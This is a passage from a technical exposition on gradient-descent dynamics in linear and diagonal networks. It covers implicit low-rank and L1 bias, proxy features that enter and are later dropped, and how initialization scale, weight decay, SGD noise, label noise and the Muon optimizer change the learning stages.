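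The example settles the conjecture, which concerns the limit of vanishing weights, but with R = 100 it has little bearing on real training runs. The two largest eigenvalues of E are then 100.5 and 99.5, so the starting map would have to be about 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller to shrink the remainder tenfold. With ordinary small weights, both directions would grow together, and they are nearly the two directions that make up the rank-2 filling. A smaller R makes a fairer test. With R = 2, the nuclear norms are 8 and 10, the eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56, and a starting map about 360 times smaller shrinks the remainder tenfold.

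Li and colleagues report that Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen, in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), found a class of matrix completion problems in which gradient flow moves towards lower rank while every norm grows without limit, so training cannot be minimizing any norm.

A 2 × 2 example shows how this can happen. Suppose the off-diagonal cells are known to be 1 and the bottom right cell is known to be 0. Any exact fit then has determinant −1, whatever the top left cell contains. Under gradient flow with balanced weights, the determinant of the map keeps its sign. If it starts positive, the product of the diagonal cells always exceeds the product of the off-diagonal cells, which approaches 1 as the fit improves. Since the bottom right cell approaches 0, the top left cell must grow towards infinity. When the top left cell is a large number M, the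 off-diagonal cells are 1 and the bottom right cell is 0, changing that 0 to 1/M would make the matrix rank 1. The map therefore gets closer to rank 1 as its norms diverge.

Razin and Cohen conjectured that rank minimization explains the outcome better than any norm.

### Low rank first, higher rank at the end

Jacot and colleagues also write that the greedy process finds the lowest-rank solution. Li and colleagues more cautiously call their algorithm a heuristic for minimizing rank. The algorithm stops at the first rank at which its search fits the data, and it may have missed a lower-rank fit.

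Training can't miss a lower-rank map that fits the data if every phase ends at the best map of its rank, as it does with whitened inputs and complete data. For incomplete data, Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for rank 1. If the largest eigenvalue of E at the origin is unique, and the first phase stays bounded and ends at a map that fits, then gradient flow from vanishingly small initial weights converges to that map. Beyond this guarantee, each phase generically ends at a local minimum among maps of its rank, which may not be the best one.

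The search fails even on a 2 × 2 matrix whose known cells are 2 in the top left and 1 in the bottom right. Putting √2 in both blanks would give a fit of rank 1. But in a two-layer network, the top left cell is the dot product of the first row of W₂ and the first column of W₁, and the bottom right cell is the dot product of the second row and the second column. These two pairs of vectors share no weights, and no known cell depends on both pairs, so they train independently.

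When the weights start as a small multiple of the identity, the map stays diagonal. The network learns the 2 first, stays near a saddle of rank 1 for a while, then learns the 1 and ends at rank 2. The greedy algorithm does the same. When the weights start small and random, each blank ends up as √2 times the cosine of the angle between the two pairs' initial hidden directions. With 32 hidden units, its magnitude is typically about 0.25, and the rank is again 2. Smaller starting weights don't help, because they leave the angle unchanged.

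This small problem is also a counterexample to part of Jacot and colleagues' conjecture, which they state for general convex losses. The saddle of rank 1 isn't a local minimum of a network with one hidden unit, because that unit could still lower the loss by starting to fit the second cell. The conjecture therefore needs some condition that excludes problems made of independent parts.

The nuclear norm fits this result better. The two measurements commute, so the proven special case applies, and the final map has the smallest possible nuclear norm, 3. However, the rank-1 filling has the same nuclear norm, so minimizing it doesn't explain why training ends at one and not the other. A construction by Arora and colleagues contains a similar case for networks of any depth. Its final map has two 1s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the fit doesn't change if a number between 0 and 1 is added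 to both off-diagonal cells in the same rows and columns as the 1s. Because the measurements are linear, adding exactly 1 also leaves the fit unchanged, and it produces a matrix of rank 1.

*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) found that the pattern of known cells matters in general. The known cells define a graph with a point for each row and column, and a line between a row and a column if the cell where they meet is known. The observations are connected if the lines link all the points into one piece. In the 2 × 2 example, the graph has two separate pieces.

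The paper's experiments covered every pattern of known cells in a 3 × 3 matrix. In a connected example, training from small weights produced a matrix with the lowest possible rank but not the smallest nuclear norm. In a disconnected example with every cell known in each piece, training reached the smallest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. In another disconnected example, it reached neither. The evidence that connected observations lead to low rank therefore comes from experiments on small matrices, whereas the failure to reach the lowest rank with disconnected observations follows directly from the training equations.

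## Diagonal networks: features learned first and later dropped

For general matrix networks, most of the saddle-to-saddle path is still a conjecture. Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion proved the whole path for a simpler model, the two-layer diagonal linear network, in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*. Their theorem covers correlated inputs and shows that a network can learn a feature early and drop it later, even though the loss does not penalize large weights.

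In a diagonal network every input feature has its own hidden unit, with one weight p going in and one weight q coming out. For a single output,

ŷ = p₁q₁x₁ + p₂q₂x₂ + … + p_d q_d x_d.

A diagonal network is linear regression in which each coefficient βᵢ is a product pᵢqᵢ. The column xᵢ contains feature i's values across the examples, and the column y contains the desired outputs.

### A threshold for each feature

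Let gᵢ = xᵢ·(y − ŷ) be the correlation of feature i with the remaining error. With τ = 1, gradient flow gives

dpᵢ/dt = gᵢqᵢ

dqᵢ/dt = gᵢpᵢ.

The features affect one another only through the g's. Let Gᵢ be the running total of gᵢ, its integral from the start of training to time t. As in the two-layer matrix network, pᵢ + qᵢ grows and pᵢ − qᵢ shrinks by the same factor, here exp(Gᵢ). Pesme and Flammarion start every feature at pᵢ = √2·α and qᵢ = 0, so that

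βᵢ = α² sinh(2Gᵢ).

Once a feature's total Gᵢ is well above zero, its coefficient is about ½α² exp(2Gᵢ), which reaches order one when Gᵢ is close to ln(1/α). This threshold is 13.8 for α = 10⁻⁶. At half the threshold, the coefficient is only 0.0000005, and at 90 percent it is still about 0.03.

The total can hardly go past the threshold, because each further unit would multiply the coefficient by more than seven. The coefficient grows until the feature no longer correlates with the remaining error, and then the total stops changing. If other features later make the correlation negative, the total falls and the coefficient shrinks towards zero. The coefficient becomes clearly negative only once the total has fallen to −ln(1/α), twice the distance it first rose to reach the threshold.

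Pesme and Flammarion derive the threshold by describing the same path differently, as a mirror flow. This is a gradient flow on β in which a potential function replaces ordinary distance. As α shrinks, the potential approaches ln(1/α) times the L1 norm of β, the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The L1 norm therefore arises from writing each coefficient as a product of two weights and starting those weights small.

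### The sequence of saddles

At any saddle of this network, each feature either has a coefficient of zero or is uncorrelated with the remaining error. The map is therefore the least-squares fit on some subset of the features. With d features there are at most 2^d such subsets, and the theorem identifies which of them training visits.

If we measure both time and the running totals in units of ln(1/α), the thresholds are at +1 and −1, and the limiting path follows a short algorithm:

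1. Start with every coefficient and every total at zero.
2. Hold the coefficients fixed while each total changes at the rate gᵢ, until a moving total reaches +1 or −1.
3. Find the coefficients with the smallest squared error under sign constraints. A coefficient can't be negative if its total is +1 or positive if its total is −1, and it has to be zero if the total is in between.
4. Stop if no feature correlates with the remaining error. Otherwise return to step 2.

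As α goes to zero, the rescaled gradient flow converges to this path uniformly on any closed, bounded time interval that contains no jump. The data only have to be in general position, which holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. The loss falls at every jump, and the path ends after finitely many jumps. If many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, the path ends at the one with the smallest L1 norm. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in Pesme and Flammarion's experiments the agreement at finite α quickly worsened after each saddle.

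They learned after submitting the paper that researchers in compressed sensing had already published the algorithm in 2013, as the adaptive inverse scale space method. That work was about reconstructing signals from few measurements and had no connection to neural networks.

Because of step 2, the next feature to enter depends on past errors as well as the current one. It is the feature whose total reaches the threshold first, which need not be the one that correlates most with the current error. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this contradicts the common belief that training leaves each saddle along the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply. That rule would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, which can end at a solution with a larger L1 norm than the network's.

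*Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) had proved a narrower result. The coefficients in its model are squares of single weights, so they can't be negative. It assumes that every feature correlates positively with the output and that no two features correlate positively with each other. These assumptions imply that there are at least as many examples as features and that every coefficient only increases, so the network never drops a feature.

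Berthier also notes that the equations are the Lotka–Volterra equations of ecology, with the coefficients as population sizes. Under his assumptions, the species help one another. Positively correlated features correspond to competing species, and one of these can drive out another.

### A proxy that enters first

The following example is a calculation with the algorithm, not a reported experiment. Take two features x₁ and x₂ of length one at right angles, and the target

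y = x₁ + 0.95x₂.

A third feature is a proxy that resembles both:

x₃ = 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.529z,

where z also has length one and is at right angles to x₁ and x₂. The target doesn't contain z, so the only exact fit has coefficients of 1, 0.95 and 0.

At the start, the correlations of the three features with the target are 1, 0.95 and 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17. The proxy, x₃, has the largest correlation because it correlates with both parts of the target. Its total reaches the threshold at time 1/1.17 = 0.85, when the other two totals are 0.85 and 0.81. The best fit using x₃ alone has a coefficient of 1.17.

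This fit removes much of the error driving the other features, so the correlation of x₁ falls to 1 − 0.6 × 1.17 = 0.298, and that of x₂ to 0.248. At these rates, x₁ needs another 0.49 units of time to reach the threshold, so it enters at time 1.34. Refitting with x₁ and x₃ gives coefficients of 0.47 and 0.89.

Now x₂ has a correlation of 0.416 with the remaining error, and its total has already reached 0.933. It enters at 1.50. All three coefficients may then be zero or positive, which allows the exact fit, and the coefficient of x₃ drops to zero.

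| Time, in units of ln(1/α) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 to 1.34 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| 1.34 to 1.50 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| From 1.50 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The first solution the network reaches therefore contains only the feature that the final solution leaves out. It is the best single-feature fit, but the second solution is not the best two-feature fit, because x₁ and x₂ together would bring the loss to zero.

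The coefficient for x₃ also rises and then falls on these data in ordinary linear regression, which has a single weight per feature. If all coefficients start at zero, it peaks at 0.51, but by then the coefficients for x₁ and x₂ have already reached 0.57 and 0.53. Correlated features are therefore enough to make a coefficient rise and fall, but the long period in which the network uses only the proxy comes from multiplying two small weights.

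At finite α the picture is less sharp. For α = 10⁻⁶ the predicted entry times are about 12, 19 and 21, but x₁ and x₂ each take five units or more to rise, so they would rise together. By a rough estimate, a clear pause between them needs α below about 10⁻¹⁵. The proxy also fades slowly. As β₃ shrinks, the other two coefficients take over its share of the fit, which leaves x₃ with a correlation of only −0.28β₃. This gives

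dβ₃/dt ≈ −0.56β₃²,

so β₃ falls roughly as 1/(0.56t), where t is the time since the drop began. It takes about 18 units to get down to 0.1 and about 180 to get down to 0.01. These times don't depend on α, which is why the drop looks instantaneous in units of ln(1/α).

### When the proxy stays

The network drops the proxy because the proxy has a z component, which the target lacks and no other feature can cancel. If z is weaker, the proxy fits the target better and lasts longer. With a z component of 0.1 instead of 0.529, x₃ still enters at 0.85, but x₁ enters at 4.6 and x₂ doesn't enter until 13.7. For most of that time the loss is only 0.012, so stopping training then would give an accurate model that relies mostly on the proxy.

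If x₃ has no z component, it is an exact combination of x₁ and x₂, and many sets of coefficients fit the target. The algorithm then ends with coefficients of 0.05 for x₁, zero for x₂ and 1.58 for x₃. This solution has an L1 norm of 1.63, compared with 1.95 for the solution that uses x₁ and x₂. Both solutions use two features, and the network keeps the proxy x₃ because using it gives a smaller L1 norm. In this example, the preference for small L1 norms is not a preference for the true sparse solution, although it is often described that way.

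### Published cases of dropped features

Pesme and Flammarion stress that the set of active features need not grow from one saddle to the next. One or more coefficients can return to zero at once, and several can become active together. They illustrate the algorithm with a two-feature problem whose exact solution is (−0.2, 2). Training goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient takes the wrong sign, returns to zero, and then takes the right sign.

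It can't change sign directly, because its total would have to jump from +1 to −1. The paper's printed correlation matrix has −0.2 in its bottom right corner, which is impossible because that entry is a squared length. A value of 0.1 reproduces all the saddles the paper lists. With that correction and a summed loss, the jumps come at times 5, 6.7 and 23.3. The last wait is long because the total has to cross the full distance between the two thresholds at a rate of only 0.12.

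An example in their appendix has three features and the solution (1, 9, 10). They use it to show two coefficients becoming active at the same moment. When the algorithm runs on this example, the first feature enters with a coefficient of 3 and drops to zero when the second enters. Its correlation with the remaining error is then exactly zero, so its total stays at the threshold. This lets it return at the same moment the third feature enters, now with a coefficient of 1. A network can therefore drop a feature that belongs in the final solution.

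Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, report a simulation in which the first feature learned is later dropped permanently. The training data had two examples and four features, so many solutions fitted it. The model belonged to a wider class of two-layer diagonal networks, in which each coefficient can be a more general function of its own weights. They started the weights at about 10⁻⁶⁰, which required arithmetic with 200 decimal places, and used a learning rate of 0.1.

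| Plateau | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1.400 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1.429 | −0.204 |

These measurements agree with the algorithm (values of about a millionth or less are shown as zero). They also show how earlier training affects which feature enters next. At the first plateau, feature 2 correlates more strongly with the remaining error (−0.3) than feature 3 does (0.1). Feature 3 still enters next because its total is already 0.7, only 0.3 below the positive threshold. Feature 2's total is 0.5, so it would have to fall by 1.5 to reach the negative threshold.

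Contrary to the theory of gradient flow, the coefficient of feature 1 ended slightly below zero, at about −10⁻⁶, without first shrinking to the size of the starting weights. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the finite learning rate, since a discrete step along a curved path lands slightly off it.

Pesme and Flammarion give a condition under which the network never drops a feature it has learned. Suppose that a solution with r nonzero coefficients exists, that any 2r features are nearly at right angles and nearly equal in length, and that the coefficients differ enough in size. Then the network learns the coefficients one at a time, from largest to smallest, each βᵢ at a time of about 1/|βᵢ|. The condition is sufficient but very strict. For coefficients of 1 and 0.95, it requires every pair of features to have a correlation of at most about 0.004, so we can't use it to judge how common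 drops are when features are moderately correlated.

Even when no feature is dropped, the order in which features enter can be a poor guide to their importance. In a simulation with five examples and four features that satisfied Berthier's earlier conditions, the last feature to enter had the second-largest final coefficient and caused the largest fall in the loss.

### The Lasso and the average of the path

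The algorithm resembles LARS (least angle regression), which computes the solutions of the Lasso. The Lasso adds an explicit penalty, λ times the L1 norm of the coefficients, to the squared loss. At a Lasso solution, every feature in use has a correlation of exactly λ or −λ with the remaining error, and no unused feature has a stronger correlation. LARS gradually lowers λ and tracks which features enter or leave the solution.

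The diagonal network obeys nearly the same rule with 1/t in place of λ, but the rule applies to correlations averaged over training so far. The correlation is linear in the coefficients, so its average is the correlation of the average coefficients. This suggests comparing the Lasso solution with the coefficients averaged over training. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proves that in the limit of small starting weights, the coefficients averaged up to time t minimize the Lasso objective with λ = 1/t, provided that each Lasso coefficient divided by λ changes in only one direction as λ falls.

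The proxy example meets this condition. In the Lasso, the proxy x₃ enters at λ = 1.17, x₁ at 0.745 and x₂ at 0.665, and the reciprocals of these values are the three jump times, 0.85, 1.34 and 1.50. Below λ = 0.665, the Lasso coefficient of x₃ is 0.714λ, so it stays positive for every positive λ in this range. The unpenalized network drops x₃ at time 1.50. After that, only the average of the network's path still contains x₃, because it includes the earlier period.

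If a dropped feature's total moves away from the threshold, the exact match fails because the feature is still part of the average, but its average correlation is weaker than the Lasso requires. Berthier proves a bound on how far the average is from optimal in such cases. The condition held in 76 percent of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four features. In the instances he plots, the average's Lasso objective was within 4 percent of the minimum, and the gap was about ten times smaller when the condition held.

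### Unequal thresholds and inherited features

So far every feature has had the same threshold. If a feature's weights start near √α instead of α, its threshold is half as far away, and the final solution minimizes a weighted L1 norm in which that feature's coefficient counts half. Zhao and colleagues work out the effect in their four-feature problem. When all coefficients count equally, the minimum uses features 3 and 4, as in the simulation. If feature 1 counts half, the minimum uses features 1 and 4, with coefficients of 1.0 and −0.71. The starting weights can therefore determine whether the network keeps a feature it learned first.

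For three or more weight matrices, Zhao and colleagues prove that the same algorithm applies, with thresholds that depend on the starting weights of each feature. The waiting times grow as a power of the starting scale, as they do in deep matrix networks. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) has a related theorem for nonlinear models that contain such products. Under stronger assumptions about the training path, the theorem shows that each stage adds at most one new product.

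A network may also begin with a feature learned on another task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses this case by starting the total of each inherited feature at +1 or −1, according to its sign, and all other totals at zero. In the proxy example, a network that inherits x₃ with a positive coefficient refits it to 1.17 at once. After that, only the reduced error drives the totals of x₁ and x₂, so by the same algorithm they enter at 3.36 and 3.76 instead of 1.34 and 1.50. The two features still replace the proxy in the end.

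With noisy data, training has to stop before the network fits the noise, so the end of the path no longer matters. Declèves and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and a strong enough signal, a suitable stopping rule lets the network recover every relevant feature before any new irrelevant one enters. An irrelevant feature from the earlier task may still be present at that point. To leading order, an inherited coefficient that keeps its sign adds nothing to the norm that training minimizes, and in general collecting more examples doesn't remove it.

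### Why aligned modes are never lost

In the two-layer matrix network with whitened inputs and aligned weights, the modes don't interact. The error s − a that drives a mode never becomes negative if the mode starts below s, so a learned mode stays learned. In the diagonal network, the corresponding quantity for the proxy is

g₃ = 1.17 − 0.6β₁ − 0.6β₂ − β₃.

When x₁ and x₂ grow, this becomes negative and pushes β₃ back down. (Even in the aligned network, single outputs can rise and fall while every mode only grows, as a later section explains.)

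Diagonal networks also keep the modes they learn if their features are white. Berthier notes that each coefficient then follows its own logistic equation and has no effect on the others. If z replaced x₃ in the example, x₁ and x₂ would enter at times 1 and 1.05, and z would never enter.

Displacement can also happen without diagonal weights. When an ordinary two-layer network with small starting weights is trained on the original three features, its coefficients first grow in the proportions 1, 0.95 and 1.17, matching the features' correlations with the output. The proxy's coefficient is again the largest at first and zero at the end, but the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ grow alongside it from the start.

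## How starting weights, noise and the optimizer change the stages

The separate stages described so far require small starting weights, layers of similar size and plain gradient descent on the whole data set. Other conditions can narrow or widen the gaps between the stages, or remove the stages. One popular optimizer finishes learning the weak modes first.

### Large and unequal layers

With weights p and q in the two layers, an aligned mode's learned strength a = pq obeys

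τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a).

The plateau comes from the first factor, which is tiny if both weights start small, so one large weight is enough to remove it.

Gradient flow keeps the difference q² − p² at its starting value, λ. Since (p² + q²)² equals (q² − p²)² + 4p²q², the equation becomes

τ da/dt = √(λ² + 4a²) (s − a).

For λ = 0 this is the logistic equation. If |λ| is much larger than s, the square root is nearly constant, and the solution is close to

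a(t) = s + (a₀ − s) exp(−|λ|t/τ).

Every mode then approaches its final strength at the same rate, as in a network with a single weight matrix. *From Lazy to Rich* proves both limits for whitened inputs and aligned weights.

The solution between the limits is also explicit. Let z = (p + q)² and R = √(4s² + λ²). Then the ratio

(z + R − 2s) / (R + 2s − z)

grows as exp(Rt/τ). In a balanced network z is 4a and R is 2s, so this is the familiar ratio a/(s − a) with its growth rate of 2s/τ. For the four items, with τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the solution gives these half-learning times:

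| λ | All living things | Animals against plants | Each narrow contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.49 | 2.15 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

The order of learning stays the same, because a stronger mode that starts from zero is always at a larger fraction of its final strength than a weaker one. But the gaps between modes nearly disappear. At λ = 10 they are about one percent of the learning time, which is too small to see in a loss curve.

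At λ = 10, training is in the lazy regime, and the larger weight of the strongest mode grows only from 3.16 to 3.26. The smaller layer still adapts to the data. At the end of training, the squares of its weights are 0.66, 0.29 and 0.10 for the three mode strengths, roughly in the ratio 7 to 3 to 1. The paper calls this a semi-structured lazy regime because the smaller layer reflects the task and the larger one hardly does. The tangent kernel barely changes because the larger layer dominates it.

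Large random weights have a similar effect even when both layers have the same scale. In a wide network, the vectors c and d of a mode start out long and nearly at right angles. If each has length 10, each only has to move by 0.05 in the direction of the other, half a percent of its length, to give the mode a strength of 1. The strength grows at a rate of (|c|² + |d|²)/τ, here 200/τ, which is about the same for all modes. Such weights are far from balanced, because W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ are large and differ from each other. *From Lazy to Rich* shows that when the weights are exactly balanced, both layers end up structured by the task, however large the weights were at the start.

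The sign of λ doesn't matter for aligned weights, but it can for weights that start in random directions. The four-item network has four hidden units and seven outputs. If its first layer starts large, the hidden units can represent any combination of the four inputs, so the second layer can learn the whole task while the first hardly changes. If the second layer starts large, its columns span a random four-dimensional part of the seven-dimensional output space, and no first layer can produce the correct outputs from it. The network first fits what it can and then has to change the direction of the large weights. *From Lazy to Rich* calls this the delayed rich regime, and the delay depends on the size of λ. In a network with more inputs than outputs, the two layers swap roles.

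The imbalance also affects relearning when a network has learned a mode of strength s and the target changes to −s. If p = q, the two weights stay equal and shrink together, so the run ends at the saddle at the origin. If λ isn't zero, the mode's strength a passes through zero at a speed of |λ|s/τ. In simulations, rounding errors eventually let balanced networks escape the saddle, but only after a very long time.

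Common starting weights are often unbalanced in this way. With LeCun initialization, which scales random weights by the number of inputs to each layer, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity as the network becomes very wide. According to the paper, Daniel Kunin and colleagues (2024) had already analyzed unbalanced networks with a single output, and Tu and colleagues (2024) had analyzed unbalanced networks with orthogonal starting weights. The paper also cites Kunin and colleagues for the finding that nonlinear networks behave differently, with a large second layer leading to fast feature learning instead of the lazy regime.

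### Plateaus far from the origin

Plateaus can occur even when the starting weights are not small. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow in a linear network preserves any linear dependence between the hidden units' weight vectors, where each vector combines a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. If all these vectors start as multiples of one vector, the network behaves like one with a single hidden unit throughout training, whatever the size of the weights.

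A large start of this kind with a tiny random remainder should therefore still produce plateaus. For the four items, suppose the mode for all living things starts with a learned strength of 10, almost four times its final value of √7, and the other modes start at 0.000001. The initial loss is 29.5. By time 0.81, the first mode has fallen to within one percent of its final value, and the loss settles near 2.5. The network then stays near this saddle until the mode for animals against plants reaches 10 percent at time 3.51, exactly the same time as from a small start.

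Only the first plateau, at the origin, is missing. The later plateaus depend on the unlearned modes having small weights, while the learned modes can have weights of any size. Large random weights remove the plateaus because they give every mode large weights.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. Let the penalty be ½κ times the sum of all squared weights. Each weight then also shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, and for a balanced two-layer network the learning equation becomes

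τ da/dt = 2a(s − κ − a).

This is the logistic equation with s − κ in place of s. A mode stronger than κ still follows an S-shaped curve, but more slowly and to a lower final strength. A mode weaker than κ shrinks to zero, because the penalty outweighs its growth from the start.

Subtracting the same number from every strength increases the ratios between them, so the stages move further apart. With a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1, the modes rise from 10 to 90 percent of their final strengths in these periods:

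| Mode | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | Final strength, κ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All living things | 1.07 to 1.90 | 1.28 to 2.30 | 2.15 |
| Animals against plants | 1.52 to 2.79 | 2.00 to 3.78 | 1.23 |
| Each narrow contrast | 2.35 to 4.55 | 4.02 to 8.41 | 0.50 |

With decay, the narrow contrasts no longer begin to rise before the network has learned to separate animals from plants.

At κ = 1.2, the network never learns the narrow contrasts. Its final map has the same two modes as the saddle with loss 1, but their strengths are reduced to 1.45 and 0.53. Weight decay can therefore make training end at a weaker version of an intermediate solution.

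Weight decay also removes imbalance, because λ shrinks as exp(−2κt/τ) instead of staying constant. An unbalanced network can then learn a mode that gradient flow from small balanced weights would never learn, and later lose it. If λ starts at 10 and κ is 1.2, each narrow contrast rises to about 0.7 by time 0.3, at nearly the same time as the other modes. As the imbalance fades, growth no longer offsets the decay, and the contrast's strength falls back to zero.

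With three or more weight matrices, the size of the start matters as well. If a mode has the same weight p in each of three layers, then

τ dp/dt = p²(s − p³) − κp.

Near zero, the decay term is always larger than the growth term, so the mode grows only if p starts above about κ/s. With κ = 0.15 and a start of 0.1 in each layer, the two broad modes grow but the narrow contrasts decay to zero, even though learning one of them would lower its share of the loss and penalty from 0.50 to 0.21. Larger starting weights would preserve them. Very small starting weights normally make the stages of a deep network clearer, but here they would prevent it from learning anything.

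### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole data set. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), Corlouer, Semler and colleagues model the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient as random noise. They assume white Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and weights that stay balanced and aligned throughout training.

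Under these assumptions, each mode follows its own equation. With τ = 1 it has the form

da = [N a^(2 − 2/N)(s − a) + drift from the noise] dt + √D dB,

where dB is a small random step with mean zero. The first term is the ordinary learning equation for N matrices. The size of the random movement depends on

D = (η/b) N² [2(s − a)² + σ²] a^(4 − 4/N),

where η is the learning rate, b the number of examples in a batch and σ² the variance of any random error in the labels.

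The noise averages to zero for the individual weights, but not for their product, which gives the extra drift. The paper's printed formula for this drift can't be right. For N = 2 it is nonzero when all the weights are zero, although the gradient of every example is zero there. A direct calculation for a network with a single mode gives

(η/b) N(N − 1) a^(3 − 4/N) [(s − a)² + ½σ²],

which does vanish at the origin.

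For accurate labels, D is 2η/b times the square of the ordinary learning speed, so the noise in a mode is strongest when the mode is learning fastest. This happens when the mode reaches half its final strength for two matrices, 60 percent for four, and two thirds in the limit of infinite depth. Corlouer and colleagues propose using these peaks to predict when a network will have fully learned a feature. The peaks come before that point, but the mode is already rising quickly when they occur, so they give little warning during the plateau.

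Label errors can hide the peak because they cause noise that continues after the network has learned the mode. In a network with two weight matrices, a peak exists only if σ is at most s/2. At σ = 0.6, the two broad modes in the four-item example would have a peak, but the narrow contrasts would not.

The equation also shows why the order of learning is robust to noise. In a two-layer network with one mode and accurate labels, noise slows the typical early growth rate by a fraction ηs/b, or 2.6 percent for s = √7, η = 0.01 and one example per batch. With the same settings and a₀ = 0.000001, chance also shifts the half-times from run to run, typically by about 0.24 for the strongest mode and 0.29 for the second. These shifts are much smaller than the 1.35 gap between the two half-times, so the second mode would rarely be learned first.

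Corlouer and colleagues trained a network with six weight matrices on a target with five modes. SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent, but more slowly. In a network with four matrices, the measured noise peaked at about the predicted times. It was proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous noise model took 30. A correction of a few percent is too small to explain this difference, so the model predicts the order better than the speed.

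Alignment is the weakest assumption. Gradient flow preserves it, but a single example usually contains several modes, so its gradient mixes them. In the paper's tests, alignment didn't always hold, but the measured noise still followed the formula qualitatively.

When the labels are accurate, the noise in SGD disappears once a mode is fully learned, and SGD ends at the same map as gradient descent. With noisy labels, the learned strength keeps fluctuating around s, with a variance of about (η/2b) N σ² s^(2 − 2/N).

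Noise has a more lasting effect when a deep network also has weight decay. With three or more matrices, a sufficiently strong mode then has two stable states, one learned and one at zero. Decay keeps a learned mode slightly below s, so its noise never stops and can eventually push the mode down to zero. At zero the noise vanishes along with the weights, so the mode stays there. Corlouer and colleagues cite Zihan Wang and Arthur Jacot (2023) for the result that SGD can jump from a higher rank to a lower one but not back. If the noise had the same size in every direction at all times, the network could also return to a higher rank.

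### Noisy labels

Label errors can also move a network out of the lazy regime. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a wide, single-output network on one example at a time and add a fresh error of +σ or −σ to the label at every step. The network starts with ordinary random weights, which would normally keep it in the lazy regime.

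Let w be the incoming weight vector of a hidden unit and v its outgoing weight. Gradient flow conserves |w|² − v², but a step of finite size changes it by

η²e²(v²|x|² − (w·x)²),

where e is the error on the current example x. In a wide network v is small, so the second term is usually larger and the difference shrinks. With accurate labels, e goes to zero as the network fits the data, and the shrinking stops. With noisy labels, e² stays near σ² and the first-layer weights keep getting smaller.

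The theorem defines a network with m hidden units as lazy as long as no unit's incoming weight vector has moved further than 1/√m from its starting point. Under conditions that include a very wide network, a small learning rate and a small target, all units leave this range with high probability by step

384 √(log m) / (σ²η²√m).

Doubling either the label noise or the learning rate cuts this time to a quarter. In a second phase, the hidden units turn towards the target direction.

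This probably doesn't restore the stages. Most of the shrinking takes about 1/(η²σ²) steps, whereas a lazy network of this kind fits its data within about 1/η steps or fewer. If the network had several modes to learn, it would learn them almost together before most of the shrinking happened. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because a network with one output and white inputs has only one mode.

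Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs and randomly replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels at each step. Test accuracy rose by around 1.5 percent, and removing a given share of the weights reduced accuracy less. In a test with 64 photographs, the first-layer weights of a wide image network shrank as the theory predicts. These experiments support the change of regime but don't measure the order in which features appear.

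### Muon and spectral descent

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the stages more than any kind of noise considered here. It has become popular because it trains large models quickly, and the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4 used it.

Gradient descent moves a weight matrix furthest along the strongest singular directions of the gradient. Muon keeps the directions but makes all nonzero singular values approximately equal to 1. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version that sets these values to exactly 1 and omits momentum.

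For an aligned mode in a two-layer network, the gradient's singular values are q(s − a) in the first layer and p(s − a) in the second. Replacing both with 1 gives, for τ = 1,

dp/dt = dq/dt = 1

until a reaches s. If both weights start near zero, they equal t, so

a(t) = min(t², s).

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves that, with whitened inputs and aligned weights, all modes grow at the same speed and each stops after a time √s. It attributes the result to Vasudeva and colleagues (2025). In the four-item example, the network finishes learning the narrow contrasts at time 1, animals against plants at 1.32 and all living things at 1.63.

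With spectral descent, the saddles no longer slow training, though they are still on the loss surface. The optimizer takes full-size steps even where the gradient is tiny, so starting closer to the origin doesn't create a plateau.

The intermediate solutions are different too. These are the outputs for the canary at the first plateau of gradient flow and at time 1 of spectral descent, when every mode has a strength of 1:

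| Property | Gradient flow | Spectral descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grow | 1 | 0.38 |
| Move | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Roots | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Fly | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Swim | 0.25 | −0.26 |

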